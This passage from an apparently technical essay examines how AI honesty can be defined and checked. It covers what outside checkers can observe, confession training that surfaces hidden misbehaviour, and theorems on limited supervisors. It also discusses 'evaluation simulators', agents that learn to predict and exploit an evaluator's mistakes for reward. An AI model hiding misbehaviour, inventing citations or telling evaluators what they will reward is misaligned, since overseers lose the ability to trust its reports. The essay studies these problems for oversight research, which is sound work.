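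Counting everything an agent can reach as part of its state has the opposite problem. An agent with a browser would be lying whenever it contradicted a reliable public page, even if the model had never received any of that page. The agent may have been careless not to check, but carelessness is a different failing from dishonesty.

### What an outside checker can observe

| Local state | What the checker needs | Likely gap |
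|---|---|---|
| Text in the window | the exact tokens the model received, including hidden reasoning | the provider may release only a summary of the reasoning |
| Text plus files | those tokens, and the files as they were at that moment | the files may have changed since |
| Complete history | the tokens from every call, in order | the scaffold may have kept only the latest summary |
| Activations | a saved copy, or the text and weights to recompute them | outsiders don't have the weights of closed models |
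| Cache | the stored keys and values, or the text and weights if nothing else affected them | the entries soon expire |
| Weights | the weights themselves, and preferably the training records | weights alone rarely show what the model learned from which document |

Even with a complete copy of the state, the checker still has to establish whether the same state could occur in a B run.

Developers can also train a model to add a confession to its answer, as OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes. OpenAI rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. OpenAI reports that models admit to misbehaviour that they hid in the main answer, and that most failed confessions come from genuine confusion. A confession can therefore reveal what a model believed. But the model can't draw on relevant text that the scaffold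 has already removed.

### The limits of text-only observation

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) proves two impossibility results using a definition of honesty that does not mention belief. Under this definition, an honest model answers correctly with probability at least 1 − ε when a question has a verifiable answer, and abstains with at least that probability when it has none.

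Their first theorem concerns a model whose reply depends only on the question. Suppose somebody asks what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. In one possible world the study exists, and in another it doesn't. The model gives each reply with the same probability in both worlds, but honesty requires it to answer if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't, each with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is below ½, the probabilities of answering and abstaining would have to add up to more than 1, so no such model can be honest in both worlds. The argument resembles the one about the Hangman host that can't store its secret word.

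This standard is very demanding. After truncation, the question about the server still has a verifiable answer, so the agent would have to name A in the A run and B in the B run. It can't do both, and it counts as dishonest even if it admits that it has lost the name.

The second theorem assumes that the model can read retrieved documents, so it could behave differently in the two worlds. A supervisor rewards its replies but can do only a limited amount of checking. If a plausible made-up reply would take more checking than that in either world, the supervisor observes the same thing in both and gives the same reward. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning algorithm that relies on these rewards can converge to honest behaviour in both worlds.

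The proof doesn't fully support this. Equal rewards don't train the model to treat these two cases differently, but it might learn to do so from other questions that are easy to check, since the documents differ between the worlds. The paper also limits its scope to supervising models already in use, which is an odd restriction for a theorem about learning.

Adding judges doesn't help if each sees only the previous judge's output. The result doesn't cover a second judge who goes back to the original material or receives additional information about how the model produced its reply.

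Mason and Anand propose that providers release the entropy of each token, which measures how uncertain the model was when it chose that token. They tested this on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. Entropy scored 0.757 at detecting bad answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows the percentage of acceptable responses when a judge chose which replies to verify.

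| How the judge chose | 10% verified | 20% verified | 30% verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 79.2 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| Entropy | 81.7 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
| Entropy, plus looking up citations | 81.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |

Without any verification, the figure was 75.8 per cent. So even the length of the reply, which comes from the text alone, was useful. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so a checker who distrusted the most confident answers would score between 0.64 and 0.72. The theorems concern cases where the supervisor's observations are identical, but in these experiments they often differed. Entropy also failed on citations, because the models were more certain when inventing them than when giving real ones.

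### Training a model to report what it believes

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define honesty as giving one's best guess. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | inputs) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | inputs)

The probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world, and the inputs are what it observes when it answers. If a referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 per cent of the time, he is still honest when he repeats one of their mistakes.

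The choice of state determines what counts as the inputs. If the inputs are the text left after truncation, and the agent considers A and B equally likely, either answer is honest. If the inputs are everything the agent has read, only "A" is honest. The definition also permits the agent to state a guess without hedging, which would count as an unsupported assertion.

Friedl and colleagues then ask whether developers can train an agent to be honest about things the developers can't observe. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess. An agent trained to say whether code is correct might learn to report its own best guess, or it might learn to predict what the evaluator will say. They call the second kind of agent an *evaluation simulator*.

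They prove two main results about this risk. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can predict from its inputs, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. In this second case, honest agents and evaluation simulators earn the same reward throughout training, so a method that treats all top-scoring agents alike could produce either.

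The second result shows only that this could happen. Real training methods may favour one kind of agent, and the theorem gives no probabilities. It also doesn't apply to a method that inspects activations and uses them to prefer honest agents. The framework assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that the agent makes no mistakes about its inputs, and that each question asks for the value of one variable. The result about predictable mistakes also assumes that the agent's answer doesn't change the world except through its reward.

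If an agent is capable enough and its inputs determine the value of Y, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Inputs determine Y when, for any inputs that can occur, only one value of Y has a probability above zero given those inputs. This condition is nearly the same as the agent knowing the value of Y in the local-state sense.

### Which results depend on the choice of state

Mason and Anand's theorem covers a model that receives only the question, so whether it applies depends on what the agent's state includes. It does not apply if the state includes a document that distinguishes the two worlds and can affect the reply. Including an unread file in the state changes what the agent counts as knowing, but the model still replies the same way in both worlds.

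The results on limited supervisors and chains of judges depend on what the checker observes, so a finer definition of the agent's state doesn't change them. We can treat the checker's observations as its local state. If one judge's output determines everything the next judge sees, the next judge can't know more about the world than the first. Knowing the entropy helps a checker who has only the reply, but someone with the weights and the exact text could compute the entropy, apart from small rounding differences.

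In Friedl and colleagues' framework, the inputs determine which answers are honest and which of the evaluator's mistakes the agent can predict. The argument that training may produce an evaluation simulator holds for any choice of inputs, as long as the best guess about the truth and the best guess about the evaluator agree throughout training and differ in some case outside training.

Suppose the evaluator relies on a list of servers that is occasionally out of date. An agent with both the operator's message and the list in its context window can see when they disagree, and in those cases it earns more reward by giving the name on the list. If the scaffold removes the list and nothing else reveals its contents, the agent can no longer predict the evaluator's mistakes, and its best strategy is to give the name in the operator's message.
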